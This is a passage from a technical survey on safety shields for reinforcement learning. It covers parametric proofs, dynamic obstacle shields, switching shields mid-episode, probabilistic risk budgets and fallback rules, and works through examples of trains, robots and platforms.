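### Proofs that hold for every parameter value

Formulas and lifting both need a finite model. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers continuous motion described by differential equations. An expert writes the shield as a rule with parameters and proves it safe once, for all parameter values. While the agent acts, the system only narrows the bounds on those parameters.

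Their simplest adaptive example is a train that must stop before a given point. When the controller commands an acceleration u, the train actually accelerates at g · u + d, where g and d are unknown. If B is the strongest braking command, the train is sure to brake at a rate of at least b = (lowest g) · B − (highest d). From speed v it can therefore stop within v²/(2b), and the shield has to keep that distance free. The shield permits a command only if the train could still stop in time after the greatest possible acceleration until the next decision and the weakest possible braking afterwards.

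Suppose the train moves at 20 m/s, B is 1 m/s² and the next decision is one second away. The controller outputs u = 0.5.

| What the system knows | Sure braking rate | Distance needed to stop now | Distance needed to permit u = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g between 0.7 and 1.3, d at most 0.2 | 0.5 m/s² | 400 m | 455 m |
| g between 0.9 and 1.1, d at most 0.1 | 0.8 m/s² | 250 m | 287 m |

The expert has to supply an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true whatever permitted action the agent takes. For the train, it says that the stopping distance is still free. The proofs must establish that:

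- the invariant implies safety;
- every permitted action preserves the invariant;
- the agent always has a permitted action while the invariant holds;
- tighter bounds can only make the invariant easier to satisfy;
- each rule for updating a bound is sound.

The fourth condition serves the same purpose as nested confidence sets in a robust shield. It ensures that an agent inside the safe region stays inside when new data changes the model.

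In a second version of the train example, the slope of the track varies in an unknown way, but its effect changes by no more than a known rate k per metre. Each noisy measurement then gives bounds on the slope's effect nearby, and these bounds loosen with distance. Averaging many measurements reduces the noise, but some of them come from further away. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s² and an update may be wrong with probability 10⁻⁸. One measurement taken at the train's position needs a margin of 0.56 m/s². Averaging 20 measurements cuts this to 0.13, but if they lie 100 metres away on average and k is 0.001, the distance adds 0.10, for a total of 0.23. If k is 0.01, the distance adds 1.0, so the single measurement needs a smaller margin than the average.

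Feng and colleagues leave this tradeoff to a learned policy, which chooses the measurements, their weights and the error probability for each update. A badly trained policy wastes data but cannot break the guarantee. It has no access to the measured values before it chooses, so it cannot pick out the favourable ones, and the system never uses the same measurement in two control cycles. The error probabilities are also drawn from a fixed safety budget. A budget of 10⁻⁷ per episode allows ten updates at 10⁻⁸ each. Once the budget is used up, the bounds stay fixed and the shield continues to protect the agent.

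The theorem guarantees that, for a safety budget ε, a run is safe throughout, including during training, with probability at least 1 − ε if the assumptions, the initial bounds and the invariant all hold at the start. It requires that the equations cover everything the real system can do and that the measurement noise is independent and has the stated distribution. The unknown quantities must also stay fixed, because the bounds only tighten. If the brakes wear out during a run, the old bound on g becomes false and the theorem no longer applies.

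The budget covers one run, so if a designer resets it for each episode, the bound for all of training is the budget times the number of episodes. In the aircraft test below, training took 400,000 steps with at most 40 per episode, so there were at least 10,000 episodes. At 10⁻⁷ per episode, the bound on the chance of any crash in training is about 0.1%, or somewhat higher if episodes ended early.

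Feng and colleagues tested four simulated tasks, one of them in two settings. The last column shows a shield that has the same proof but does not update its bounds.

| Task | Unshielded: reward | Unshielded: crashes in training | Adaptive shield: reward | Fixed shield: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train going up and down one hill | 8.3 | 111 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on varied tracks, uneven slopes, little noise | 10.0 | 103 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
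| Train on varied tracks, even slopes, more noise | 9.5 | 94 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 326 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Plane avoiding another plane | 6.7 | 987 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Neither shield allowed a crash during or after training. This follows from the theorem when the simulator satisfies its assumptions, so the result does not test whether those assumptions hold for a real train. The rewards are more informative. The adaptive shield recovered most of the reward lost with the fixed shield, which prevented the robot from learning the bridge task at all. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp to light up its surroundings, and follow the bank until it saw the bridge.

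Shielding added at most 15% to the computing time in training. The expert's time is the larger burden. The four tasks produced 32 proof obligations, of which software proved 27 automatically or with trivial help. An experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour. Someone still has to find the invariant, which may be the hardest part for a complicated machine.

### When the safety requirement changes

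In the bridge task, unlike the others, the unknown is part of the safety requirement, because the robot knows how it moves but not which places are dangerous. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) study this case for a robot that sees only nearby obstacles in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*. The robot's motion model never changes, but the obstacles in view change at almost every step.

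A grid of 400 cells, each free or blocked, has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements of obstacles, which is too many to compute a shield for each. Corsi and colleagues instead compute 400 shields in advance, one for each cell, as if that cell held the only obstacle. When the robot sees several obstacles, the system keeps only the actions that all the shields for those cells permit in each state, and then solves the safety game with the remaining actions.

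The second step is necessary because two shields can each allow a way out that the other blocks. Suppose a robot in a narrow passage can only turn left or right. The shield for an obstacle on the left permits turning right, and the shield for an obstacle on the right permits turning left. With both obstacles present, neither action is allowed, so the robot must not enter the passage. Corsi and colleagues prove that this step produces the most permissive shield for the combined requirement on the given grid. Solving this game takes less time than starting from scratch because the system can ignore any action that a prepared shield already blocks.

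They tested three grids, with 70 random navigation tasks on each.

| Grid | Building the model | Computing the separate shields | Total preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 2 min 12 s | 1 min | 3 min 12 s |
| Medium | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s | 7 min 15 s |
| Fine | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s | 19 min |

On average, adapting the shield then took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step. Computing a new shield from scratch took up to five times as long, and the difference was largest on the fine grid. The robot's model uses steps of 0.1 seconds, so a real robot with the same timing would have to stop and wait whenever an adaptation took a second.

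Corsi and colleagues compared their method only with full recomputation. If obstacles appear but never disappear, the backward search for added outcomes can put each new bad state into its queue and continue, without any prepared shields. Combining shields is more useful for a moving robot, because obstacles both enter and leave its view.

All 400 prepared shields depend on the same model of the robot's motion, so any of them may be wrong if new data add a possible outcome to that model.

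In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026) prepare for changing goals and broken actuators by computing a template, a short list of rules that describes a whole family of successful strategies. Some rules forbid an action outright, others limit how many times it can be used, and others require the agent to repeatedly take one of a group of actions if it keeps returning to certain states. If one action becomes unavailable, the remaining strategies usually include one that still works. The template depends only on the graph, so new probability estimates never invalidate it. For the same reason, it cannot keep the risk within a chosen limit such as 5%.

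### When preparation pays back

Let C be the preparation time, e the time for one update with the prepared result, and s the time to solve the model again. If e < s, preparation saves time overall after more than C/(s − e) updates. Otherwise, it never does. The first two rows of the next table use assumed times. The other rows use preparation times from Corsi and colleagues and assumed update times within the range they reported.

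| Case | Preparation | Prepared update | Solving again | Updates to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas for a small gridworld | 1 min | 1 ms | 5 ms | 15,000 |
| Formulas for a large model | 2 h | 1 s | 1 min | 123 |
| Fine robot grid, five times faster | 19 min | 1 s | 5 s | 285 |
| Fine robot grid, twice as fast | 19 min | 1 s | 2 s | 1,140 |

The break-even point in the third row may be too high. Corsi and colleagues count no preparation time for the method that recomputes every shield, but that method also uses the grid model, which takes 9 minutes 35 seconds to build. If both methods have to build it, the extra preparation takes 9 minutes 25 seconds and the break-even point falls to 142 updates.

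For most of the training runs in the earlier sections, preparing formulas in advance would take more time than it saved. Brorholt and colleagues recompute their shield between five and 40 times in a run, and their models are small enough to solve in milliseconds. Even for the large model in the table, formulas save time only after 123 updates, while a doubling schedule uses about six. By contrast, a robot that adapts its shield at every step of 0.1 seconds makes more than 285 updates in half a minute.

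The count of updates toward the break-even point starts again whenever the prepared result becomes invalid. A formula stays valid when the estimates change, so its count continues until the agent discovers a new transition. For the combined shields, the count continues until the model of the robot's motion has to change. A manufacturer with 100 identical robots can prepare one formula for all of them, since the formula is the same even if the robots' estimates differ. At 40 updates per robot, the fleet makes 4,000 updates, well past the break-even point for the large model.

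Besides reducing total computing time, preparing in advance can shorten the delay before the shield reflects a new model. If the agent acts every 0.02 seconds and the solver takes a minute, the agent takes 3,000 steps under the old shield before the new one is ready. A formula for a single risky action can give the action's new value before the next step. A designer can therefore keep formulas for the few most dangerous actions, use them to block those actions at once when needed, and leave the rest of the shield to the solver.

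## Switching shields during an episode without losing the guarantee

A new shield often arrives in the middle of an episode, when the agent is in a state it reached under the old shield. In a safety game, the agent stays safe across the switch if the models are accurate enough and the agent is in a suitable state at that moment.

### The switching theorem

Let Post*(s, a) be the set of outcomes that action a can really have in state s. A model covers the environment if Post*(s, a) lies inside the model's Post(s, a) for every state and action. Suppose the agent starts in the winning region of its first shield and takes only permitted actions. Then it never enters a bad state, however often the system replaces the shield, if

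- every model covers the environment for as long as its shield is in use, and
- at every switch, the agent's current state lies in the new shield's winning region.

To prove this, we show that the agent is always in the winning region W of the shield in use.

1. The agent starts in W by assumption.
2. Suppose it is in W before a step. Every state in W has a permitted action, and all the outcomes that the model lists for a permitted action lie in W. The model covers the environment, so the real outcome is one of these, and the agent is still in W after the step.
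3. A switch does not move the agent, and the agent's state lies in the new winning region.
4. No winning region contains a bad state, so the agent never enters one.

The proof does not depend on the number of switches, so a system could install a new shield after every action. The proof also does not require successive models to resemble one another.

If the confidence sets are nested, the agent passes the state test at every switch, because each new model contains only outcomes that the previous one contained, and removing outcomes cannot shrink the winning region. In the platform example, an agent that has followed the version 3 shield is on platform 0 or 1, and both are in the larger winning region of version 4.

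A learner can keep its sets nested by intersecting each new set with the previous one. An agent therefore fails the test only if the learner has discarded valid information or an earlier model left out a real outcome. The switch from version 2 to version 3 is an example of the second case if moving back from platform 2 really can cause a fall.

### Goals that the agent must eventually reach

The theorem does not extend to requirements such as "the robot must eventually reach a charger". Suppose a corridor has squares numbered 0 to 10 with a charger at each end, and the robot starts on square 5. Its first controller heads left. When the robot reaches square 2, the system installs a controller that heads right, and when it reaches square 8, the system installs one that heads left. If the system keeps switching this way, the robot never reaches a charger, even though it could reach one from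 every state it visits and each controller would get it there within eight steps if left in place.

A safety violation happens at a particular step, so avoiding it at each step is enough. But if the robot must eventually reach the charger, there is no particular step at which it has failed, so every switch can postpone success without breaking any rule.

A deadline solves the problem. Each controller has a bound on the number of steps it still needs, and the system switches to a new controller only if its bound is no larger than the number of steps left in the old controller's bound. On square 2, the old controller needs two more steps and the new one needs eight, so the system keeps the old one. If the models are nested and every controller minimizes its worst-case number of steps, the new controller always meets this condition, because removing outcomes cannot lengthen the worst case. The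 robot then reaches a charger within the first controller's bound, however many times the system switches.

*Live Synthesis* (Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger, 2021) studies replacement controllers for systems that cannot stop, such as power plants. A controller may still have obligations when it is replaced, such as a request it must eventually grant. A new controller synthesized from its own requirements alone may never grant that request. In one example, a satellite collects measurements from several base stations on Mars and answers each with an instruction. When one station breaks down, the satellite needs a new controller, but another station may still be waiting for its instruction.

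In this approach, the new controller must satisfy its own requirements and meet any obligations the old one left open. The old requirements create no new obligations after the switch, so a rule that must always hold, such as a safety rule, continues only if the new requirements repeat it. The system runs an obligation monitor, an automaton that follows the old controller and records its open obligations.

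Finkbeiner and colleagues distinguish updates that work from every situation the old controller could be in from updates that work only from some. In their experiments, 17 of the 21 updates worked from every situation. The exceptions included an update to a program that shares a resource among clients and must not grant access without a request. Extending the program from two clients to three was possible from only 6 of the 11 monitor states, because an old obligation could force a grant that the new rules counted as unrequested. A system can handle this as it would a failed state test, by waiting until the monitor reaches a state that allows the update. In the worst case, finding a replacement controller is in the same complexity class as ordinary synthesis from temporal requirements, which can take time doubly exponential in the length of the requirements.

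If the system keeps replacing controllers, a request can be postponed forever, even though each controller inherits the obligation to grant it. Each one can be replaced before it does so. The new controller therefore has to inherit the deadline along with the obligation.

### The overall guarantee and what voids it

With a learned model, the guarantee relies on every model covering the environment. Let δ be the probability that at least one confidence set during training excludes the true environment. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters a bad state in any episode. If the designer knows the graph, δ is zero, because the safety game uses no estimates. If the learner deletes outcomes using an assumed minimum probability, δ is the probability that it ever deletes one that can actually occur.

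The guarantee covers the whole of training, so with δ = 0.01 there is a 99% chance that no accident ever happens. A separate 99% guarantee for each episode would be much weaker, since it would allow about 100 accidents in 10,000 episodes.

Three things void the guarantee:

- The agent takes actions outside the shield. If the agent of Brorholt and colleagues explores with ε = 0.05 and the shield blocks half the actions in every state, the agent takes at least one blocked action in about 92% of episodes of 100 steps. A blocked action may take it out of W. If it happens to land in W, the theorem applies again from there.
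- The intervals are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can use such intervals because they build only one shield. Repeated updates need confidence sequences instead.
- The environment changes. In the grid test of Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues, a game model that listed only the neighbouring square would have failed at the first move on the slippery floor, whether or not the system ever switched shields.

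### Installing the new shield

The agent can keep acting while the solver runs, so the installation has to allow for everything that happens in the meantime.

1. Copy the current counts and compute the new shield from the copy in the background. The agent continues under the old shield.
2. When the solver finishes, wait until the agent has completed its current action and has not yet chosen the next one.
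3. Check whether the agent has seen any outcome since the copy that the new model excludes. If so, add the outcome and update the winning region with the backward search.
4. Find the state in the new model that corresponds to the agent's present situation, including whatever the shield has to remember.
5. Test whether that state lies in the new winning region.
6. If it does, replace the whole shield in one operation and offer the agent its new permitted set. If it does not, the system needs a separate rule for recovery.

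The test in step 5 must use the agent's state at the moment of installation, because the agent may take thousands of steps between the copy and the switch. Suppose the agent was on platform 1 when the system copied the data, and the new shield is the one for version 3, with the winning region {0, 1}. A test of that earlier state would succeed. But the old shield permits the move to platform 2, so the agent may be there by the time of the switch, and the new shield permits no action from that platform.

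Replacing the whole shield at once prevents the agent from acting under a mixture of two versions. If a program updates the permitted sets state by state, it might first update platform 1 from version 3 to version 4, which permits the move to platform 2. An agent that moves there before the program updates platform 2 has no permitted action.

When the shield changes, the agent may have chosen an action from the old permitted set but not yet carried it out. The action's outcomes lie in the old winning region, but some may lie outside the new one, so the system should discard the choice and let the agent choose again. This is unnecessary with nested sets, because the old region lies inside the new one.

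### Carrying over the shield's memory

Some shields track more than the agent's position. In the water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues, each valve setting must last at least three seconds, so the shield keeps a timer. Suppose the valve has been open for three seconds and the level is 98 litres. The agent can safely close the valve now. But if the new shield starts its timer at zero, it will treat the valve as if it had just opened and require it to stay open for three more seconds, which would add at least three litres and overflow the tank. The state test would then fail although the agent is in no danger.

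The opposite mistake is to start the timer at three seconds. If the valve opened only one second ago, the new shield would allow the agent to close it immediately, which breaks the rule that limits wear. The system has to copy the timer's real value, and if the two shields store their memory in different forms, it has to recompute the new memory from the history of the episode.

Learned automata always need this kind of recomputation. The learner builds its states anew each time, so state 7 of the old automaton and state 7 of the new one may stand for different situations. The system in *Automata Learning meets Shielding* runs the learned MDP in parallel with the agent to track the agent's current state in the model. It learns a new MDP only after a set number of complete episodes, so each new MDP starts from its initial state when the agent begins a new episode.

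To switch shields in the middle of an episode, the system can start the new automaton in its initial state and replay the episode's actions and observations so far, in order. The replay ends in a single state, because in these automata no action can lead from one state to two different states with the same observation. The automata of Waga and colleagues are deterministic, so replay works there too. Replaying 100 steps takes 100 table lookups. For a very long episode, the system can replay most of it in the background and only the last steps at the moment of the switch.

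The replay can stop partway if the agent has taken a step that the new automaton does not contain. Including the unfinished episode in the learner's data makes this less likely, because merging states never removes a recorded history from the automaton. Only steps taken after the data was copied can then be missing. If one is missing, the system cannot determine the agent's state in the new model and so cannot run the state test. It should then wait until the next episode to switch shields, unless the old shield has become dangerous.

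A replay can succeed even when the automaton is wrong. If the learner has merged a dangerous situation with a harmless one, the replay can end in a state that passes the test while the agent is in danger.

### Switching at once or waiting for the episode to end

At the start of an episode, the agent is in a starting state, the timers and budgets have their initial values, and there is no history to replay. The system can test the possible starting states in advance, so it can find any problems before installing the new shield. Waiting for the next episode is practical when episodes last two seconds, but not for a robot that runs for months without a reset.

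Whether waiting is safe depends on why the system needs a new shield. If the new data only rule out outcomes, the old shield remains sound, and waiting only loses some reward.

Keeping the old shield is unsafe if the agent has just observed an outcome that the old model excludes, or if the data show that a risk has risen. Suppose the risk of falling when moving back from platform 2 has jumped to 20%, and the agent would visit platform 2 ten more times before the episode ends. Waiting until then to switch shields would bring an 89% chance of a fall. If an unexpected outcome has already taken the agent out of the old winning region, the old shield permits no actions. The new shield may permit a safe action there, and the designer should install it at once.

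New obstacles are another reason not to wait until the episode ends. When they appear in a robot's view, they add bad states, and the old shield may lead the robot into those states even though its model of the robot's motion is still correct.

### Risk that adds up across steps

The switching theorem does not apply to a probabilistic shield that applies its threshold separately in each state. The states where some action meets the threshold do not form a closed region, because an action with a safety value of 0.96 can still lead by chance to a state where no action meets the threshold. The agent can therefore leave the region even if the shield never switches.

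The threshold also does not limit the total risk, as the repeated trips to platform 2 showed. Ten successive actions with a 5% risk each give about a 40% chance of at least one accident, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, examine whether a better shield design could avoid the problem. The shield should keep the probability of ever reaching a bad state within a given limit for every agent, and never interfere with an agent that already respects the limit. If the limit is zero, the shield from a safety game does both. They prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with five states in which no shield can do both.

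For a limit of 50%, the MDP amounts to an agent entering one of two rooms, each with probability 50%. Each room has a safe action and an action that certainly ends in a crash. An agent that would choose the crash in only one of the rooms has a total risk of 50%, which is acceptable. Suppose the agent is in the left room and chooses the crash. The shield observes only this room, so it can't tell what the agent would do in the right one. If it blocks the crash, it may be interfering with an acceptable agent. If it permits the crash, it must block the one in the right room, because an agent that crashes in both rooms has a risk of 100%. But blocking the crash in the right room interferes with an agent that would crash only there, which is also acceptable.

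### Shields that keep count of past risk

Heck and colleagues propose several shields that give up part of one guarantee or the other. One of their examples is like a path with three hazards, each with a 10% chance of a bad outcome. The agent can avoid the first two but not the last, and the limit on total risk is 20%. Taking one avoidable hazard gives a total risk of 19%, and taking both gives 27.1%. The rule of Jansen and colleagues, with a factor of 0.5, permits both, because at each hazard it compares a risk of 19% with the safest alternative's 10%.

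A lenient shield adds up the extra risk the agent has taken so far. Each step adds the increase in the lowest achievable risk, multiplied by the probability of reaching that step. The safest path has a risk of 10%, so the agent may add up to 0.10. The first hazard adds 0.09, which is allowed. The second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 and bring the sum to 0.171, so the shield blocks it. This shield never interferes with an agent that respects the limit. In the two rooms, however, each crash adds exactly 0.5, so the shield allows both crashes and the total risk can reach 100%.

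A strict shield instead permits a risky action only once the agent has been careful enough to stay within the limit even if it behaved as dangerously as possible on every other branch. On the path, the most dangerous agent has a risk of 27.1%, so the agent must first lower this by 7.1 percentage points. Avoiding the first hazard lowers it by 8.1 points, and the shield then permits the second. But it blocks an agent that wants to take the first hazard and avoid the second, although that agent's total risk would be only 19%. The strict shield always keeps to the limit, but in the experiments it permitted no more than a shield that allows only the safest actions. Heck and colleagues call the two shields "optimistic" and "pessimistic", referring to what the agent might do on other branches, not to probability intervals.

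Between the two lie what Heck and colleagues call saturated shields, which keep to the limit and cannot permit any further policy without exceeding it. In the two rooms, one saturated shield permits the crash only on the left and another only on the right. Heck and colleagues prove that such shields always exist but give no algorithm that computes one in general. They approach one step by step:

1. Start with a shield that permits only the safest actions.
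2. Take a situation from the agent's log, meaning the whole history of an episode up to some point and the choice that the agent proposed there.
3. Add this choice to the shield, and compute the highest total risk that any agent could reach under the enlarged shield.
4. Keep the addition if this risk is within the limit, and otherwise undo it. Repeat from step 2.

The order of the log matters, because a useless choice added early can use up the risk that a useful one needs later.

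### Why these shields change only between episodes

The same construction can run while the agent acts. The shield blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, and the system adds the choice after the episode if the limit allows. Updating the shield at every step would avoid this delay, but Heck and colleagues prove that doing so can allow unsafe policies even though each individual shield is safe.

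The two-room example shows why. Suppose the agent crashes whenever the shield permits it. If it enters the left room, the system adds the left crash to the shield, finds a total risk of 50%, and permits the crash. If it enters the right room, the system adds the right crash to the same original shield, also finds 50%, and permits that crash. The agent therefore crashes in whichever room it enters. If the system updates the shield only between episodes, the first episode ends without a crash, and later shields permit a crash only in the room the agent entered in that episode.

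Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a corridor with slippery cells, two drone delivery tasks and a power management problem, with models of 15 to about 87,000 states. The next table gives the results for one of the drone tasks, with a risk limit of 20% and an agent that maximizes only reward. Without a shield, this agent has a risk of 24.0%.

| Shield | Total risk | Actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
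| Only the safest actions | 0.0% | 20.7% |
| Threshold relative to the safest action | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built between episodes | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from a log in advance | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built from a log, ignoring history | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The relative threshold had no effect here, and the shields that use the history gave the agent the most freedom within the limit. They helped less when the agent chose its actions at random. In the same drone task, the shield built between episodes then permitted only the safest actions, probably because a random agent seldom repeats a long history.

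The shield built between episodes answered 700 to 1,800 queries a second, including simulation time, which is fast enough for an agent that acts every 0.02 seconds. The shields used less than 500 megabytes of extra memory. These tests assumed the probabilities were known exactly. Heck and colleagues say their method can be combined with learned models that come with formal accuracy guarantees, but they did not test this.

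### Switching with a violation budget

The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can be switched safely during an episode, although they build it only once. Besides the remaining violation budget y, it stores the state q of an automaton that tracks the safety requirement. Before each step, the agent also chooses how to divide the budget among the possible next states. In the two-room example, it decides at the entrance whether to give the whole budget to the left room, to the right room, or part of it to each. The theorem about the five-state MDP does not apply, because the agent declares its plan for both rooms before chance determines which one it enters.

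Suppose that the system replaces the shield in the middle of an episode and copies y and q unchanged. It installs the new shield only if the new table's upper bound on the risk, β(s, q), is at most y. Then the total risk stays within the initial budget p through any number of switches, as long as the models cover the environment:

1. At the start, the budget is p.
2. Every permitted choice keeps the average budget after the next step at or below the present one, even for the worst probabilities in the model. The true probabilities are in the model, so the true average does not rise either.
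3. A switch leaves the budget unchanged.
4. The average budget over all possible runs is therefore never above p. A run that has violated the requirement has budget 1, because the table assigns risk 1 to a violation. So the probability of a violation is at most p.

If the confidence sets are nested, a table that was valid before the update stays valid after it, so the system can always find a new table that passes the test at the switch.

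For a learned model, the designer has to add δ, the probability that a model ever fails to cover the environment, so the bound for each episode becomes p + δ. With p = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 6%. Resetting the budget to p at a switch would break step 3, because an agent that had already used most of its budget would get a new one. With frequent switches, its risk could build up as it does under a threshold applied in each state.

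## Handling an agent that is outside the new safe region

Recomputing a shield can leave the agent in a state that is no longer classed as safe. In a safety game, the state then lies outside the new winning region W. With a probabilistic shield, no action in the state meets the threshold θ. Either way, the shield permits no action, but the agent must still act at the next step, and even standing still can be risky.

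### How an agent ends up outside

The agent may be outside W because the model has gained an outcome, such as a possible fall. The agent rarely learns of a fall risk by falling, because a fall ends the episode. The data usually come from earlier episodes that the solver has only just finished processing, or from another robot that shares the model. A new outcome can also be harmless in itself but still carry the agent out of W, for example onto a ledge with no safe way down.

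An agent can end up outside the new safe region because a risk estimate has risen, as in the earlier example where the risk of moving back from platform 2 rose to 0.08. The environment may also have changed since the agent arrived. With a probabilistic shield, the agent can also leave the safe region by chance alone.

Under a robust shield with nested confidence sets and fixed settings, an update cannot exclude a state that met the threshold before.

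A robust shield can produce an empty permitted set because the state is dangerous or because the intervals are wide, as in most states before the first data arrive. Computing the optimistic values as well distinguishes the two cases. Suppose that θ is 0.05 and moving back is the safest action on platform 2. If its risk lies between 0.06 and 0.09, even the optimistic value is only 0.94, so the state is too risky as long as the interval is correct, and more data will not help. If the risk lies between 0.01 and 0.12, as in the earlier example, the state may be acceptable.

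This distinction matters most when the response is expensive, such as calling a technician. Early in training, a robot that called one in every excluded state would do so at nearly every step.

### Permitting only actions close to the safest one

The usual fallback rule ranks the actions and permits the best ones. Brorholt and colleagues use a version that depends on m, the largest Qₕ(s, a) over the actions in state s. If m is at least 1 − θ, the shield applies the threshold as usual. Otherwise it permits every action with Qₕ(s, a) ≥ m − κ. Their defaults are θ = 0.05 and κ = 0.01, so if the safest action has a risk of 30%, the shield permits actions with a risk of up to 31%.

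The rule's risk limit jumps at the 5% threshold. If the safest action has a risk of 4.9%, the shield blocks actions with a risk above 5%. If the safest action has a risk of 5.1%, the shield permits risks up to 6.1%, so a slightly more dangerous state leaves the agent more freedom.

The κ rule gives a weaker guarantee than the threshold. Galesloot and colleagues, who use it with κ between 0.01 and 0.05, prove their theorem only for the case where every state has an action that meets the threshold. But if the lookahead is unlimited and the probabilities are correct, each permitted action raises the lowest achievable risk by at most κ on average, so after n steps the total risk is at most the initial lowest risk plus nκ. For an agent that starts with a lowest risk of 5%, five steps with κ = 0.01 give a bound of 10%.

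When κ = 0, the agent's total risk equals the lowest achievable risk. Heck and colleagues similarly define the safest actions as those that leave the lowest achievable risk unchanged.

The relative rule of Jansen and colleagues, with its factor δ, never needs a separate fallback, but it becomes loose in the most dangerous states. If δ = 0.5 and the safest action has a risk of 40%, the rule permits an action with a risk of 80%. By the same argument as for κ, the lowest achievable risk can grow by a factor of up to 1/δ at each step. With δ = 0.8, a risk of 5% can reach about 15% after five steps. Jansen and colleagues allow δ to depend on the lowest risk in each state, so a designer can raise it towards 1 in dangerous states.

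### How a short lookahead traps the agent

Suppose that in version 3 of the platforms, staying on platform 2 carries a 0.02 probability of a fall at every step, and moving back carries a one-time probability of 0.05. The threshold θ is 0.03, so with a lookahead of two or more steps, no action on platform 2 meets the threshold and the agent needs a fallback rule. The table gives the risk of each action, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.

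| Lookahead | Risk of staying | Risk of moving back | Safest action only | κ = 0.01 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 3.96% | 5% | stay | stay | stay |
| 3 steps | 5.88% | 5% | move back | both | both |
| 4 steps or more | 6.90% | 5% | move back | move back | move back |

With a lookahead of two steps, staying twice has a risk of 1 − 0.98² = 3.96%, which is lower than the 5% risk of leaving at once, so the shield makes the agent stay. The shield gets the same result at every later step, so the agent never moves back. It falls after 50 steps on average, and the chance of a fall within 100 steps is 87%.

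Each of these decisions is correct for the next two steps, but together they are a mistake because the lookahead moves with the agent, so the risk of leaving is always one decision away. With a three-step lookahead, an agent that takes the safest action leaves, but the κ rule still permits staying because its value of 0.941 is within 0.01 of the 0.95 for leaving. An agent rewarded for staying may then stay until it falls.

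No fixed lookahead is long enough for every model. Suppose staying carries a risk of 0.05% per step and moving back still carries 5%. Over a lookahead of 100 steps, the risk of staying is 4.88%, which is lower than the 5% for moving back, so the shield makes the agent stay. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the agent would then have about a 39% chance of falling.

If the episode really ends in 100 steps, however, staying is the safer choice. A designer who knows the episode length can set the lookahead at each step to the number of steps left. Value iteration already computes the values for every shorter lookahead, so the program only has to store them.

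### Returning to the winning region

For episodes without a fixed end, the shield can instead pick the action that makes a return to W most likely. Let R(s) be the highest achievable probability of reaching W before a bad state:

- R(s) = 1 for every state in W, and R(s) = 0 for every bad state.
- For all other states, R(s) is the largest value of Σ T(s, a, s′) · R(s′) over the actions a.

On platform 2, moving back gives 0.95 and staying gives 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931, so the agent moves back. If it reaches platform 1, it is in the new winning region and the switching theorem applies again. The agent's chance of never entering a bad state is therefore at least R(s) if the probabilities are correct. With an interval MDP, the worst-case value of R(s) is a lower bound on this chance for every model within the intervals.

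An agent outside W always ends up either in W or in a bad state, so maximizing the probability of return is the same as maximizing the probability of staying safe over an unlimited lookahead. But the return rule also works with a short lookahead if the calculation starts from V₀ = 1 in W and V₀ = 0 everywhere else. On platform 2, one step is enough, because staying has value 0 and moving back has value 0.95. The lookahead must be long enough to reach W, because if W is ten steps away and the lookahead is five, every action has value 0 and the rule cannot rank them.

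Model predictive control, which plans a fixed number of steps ahead and replans after each one, commonly prevents this kind of trap in a similar way. Each plan must end in a region where the controller can remain safe indefinitely. After one step, the rest of the old plan plus one more step inside that region is a valid new plan, a property called recursive feasibility. Recursive feasibility survives a model update if the new set of plausible models lies inside the old one, because a plan that works for every model in the old set then works for every model in the new set. A shield can use W as the final region, under the same condition on updates. The argument does not help an agent that an update has already put outside the safe region, because its old plan may no longer work.

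In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) object to methods that define safety by regions of states, including some based on predictive control. They give an MDP in which a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state, but the unsafe one takes it too often. Platform 2 is similar because the risk adds up over repeated visits.

A designer may want the agent to return to a target smaller than W, such as a charging station. Waiting safely can then have the same return probability as heading for the station, so an agent allowed to do either may wait forever. Among actions with the same return probability, the shield should pick one that shortens the expected time to the target.

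### When only the graph is known

A safety game has no probabilities to rank actions by. Faella (2008), in *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States*, argues that an agent should still play well from states where it cannot force a win, because the real environment may be random or even helpful, and the model may give the environment moves it cannot actually make. He compares two ways to choose actions in these states.

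In one approach, the agent assumes that all outcomes of an action are equally likely and maximizes its chance of winning. On platform 2, this assumption gives moving back a 50% chance of winning and staying first at most 25%, so the agent moves back. The weakness of this approach is that a rare outcome counts as much as a common one.

The other definition makes no assumption about the environment. It rules out a strategy only if another does at least as well against every behaviour of the environment and better against some. Faella calls the remaining strategies admissible. He proves that they are exactly those that win whenever the agent can force a win, and otherwise keep a win possible if the environment cooperates. This excludes an action that is certain to end in a fall when another might not. It doesn't settle the choice on platform 2, because staying might end in a fall when moving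 back would not, or the reverse, depending on how the environment behaves. Both strategies are therefore admissible, and an agent that stays forever meets the definition.

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) contrasts such strategies with robust synthesis, which satisfies the requirements as well as it can against the worst-case environment. It also treats good behaviour in lost states as important to a desirable system. For a learned model, even rough probability estimates are usually more useful than either approach, because they distinguish a fall that happened once in 1,000 moves from one that happened in half of them.

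### Stopping, resetting or handing over

Stopping is an action like any other, so its safety guarantee depends on what can happen to an agent that stands still. A robot on solid ground can safely switch off its motors, but a drone in the air cannot. An agent that stops on platform 2 stays there.

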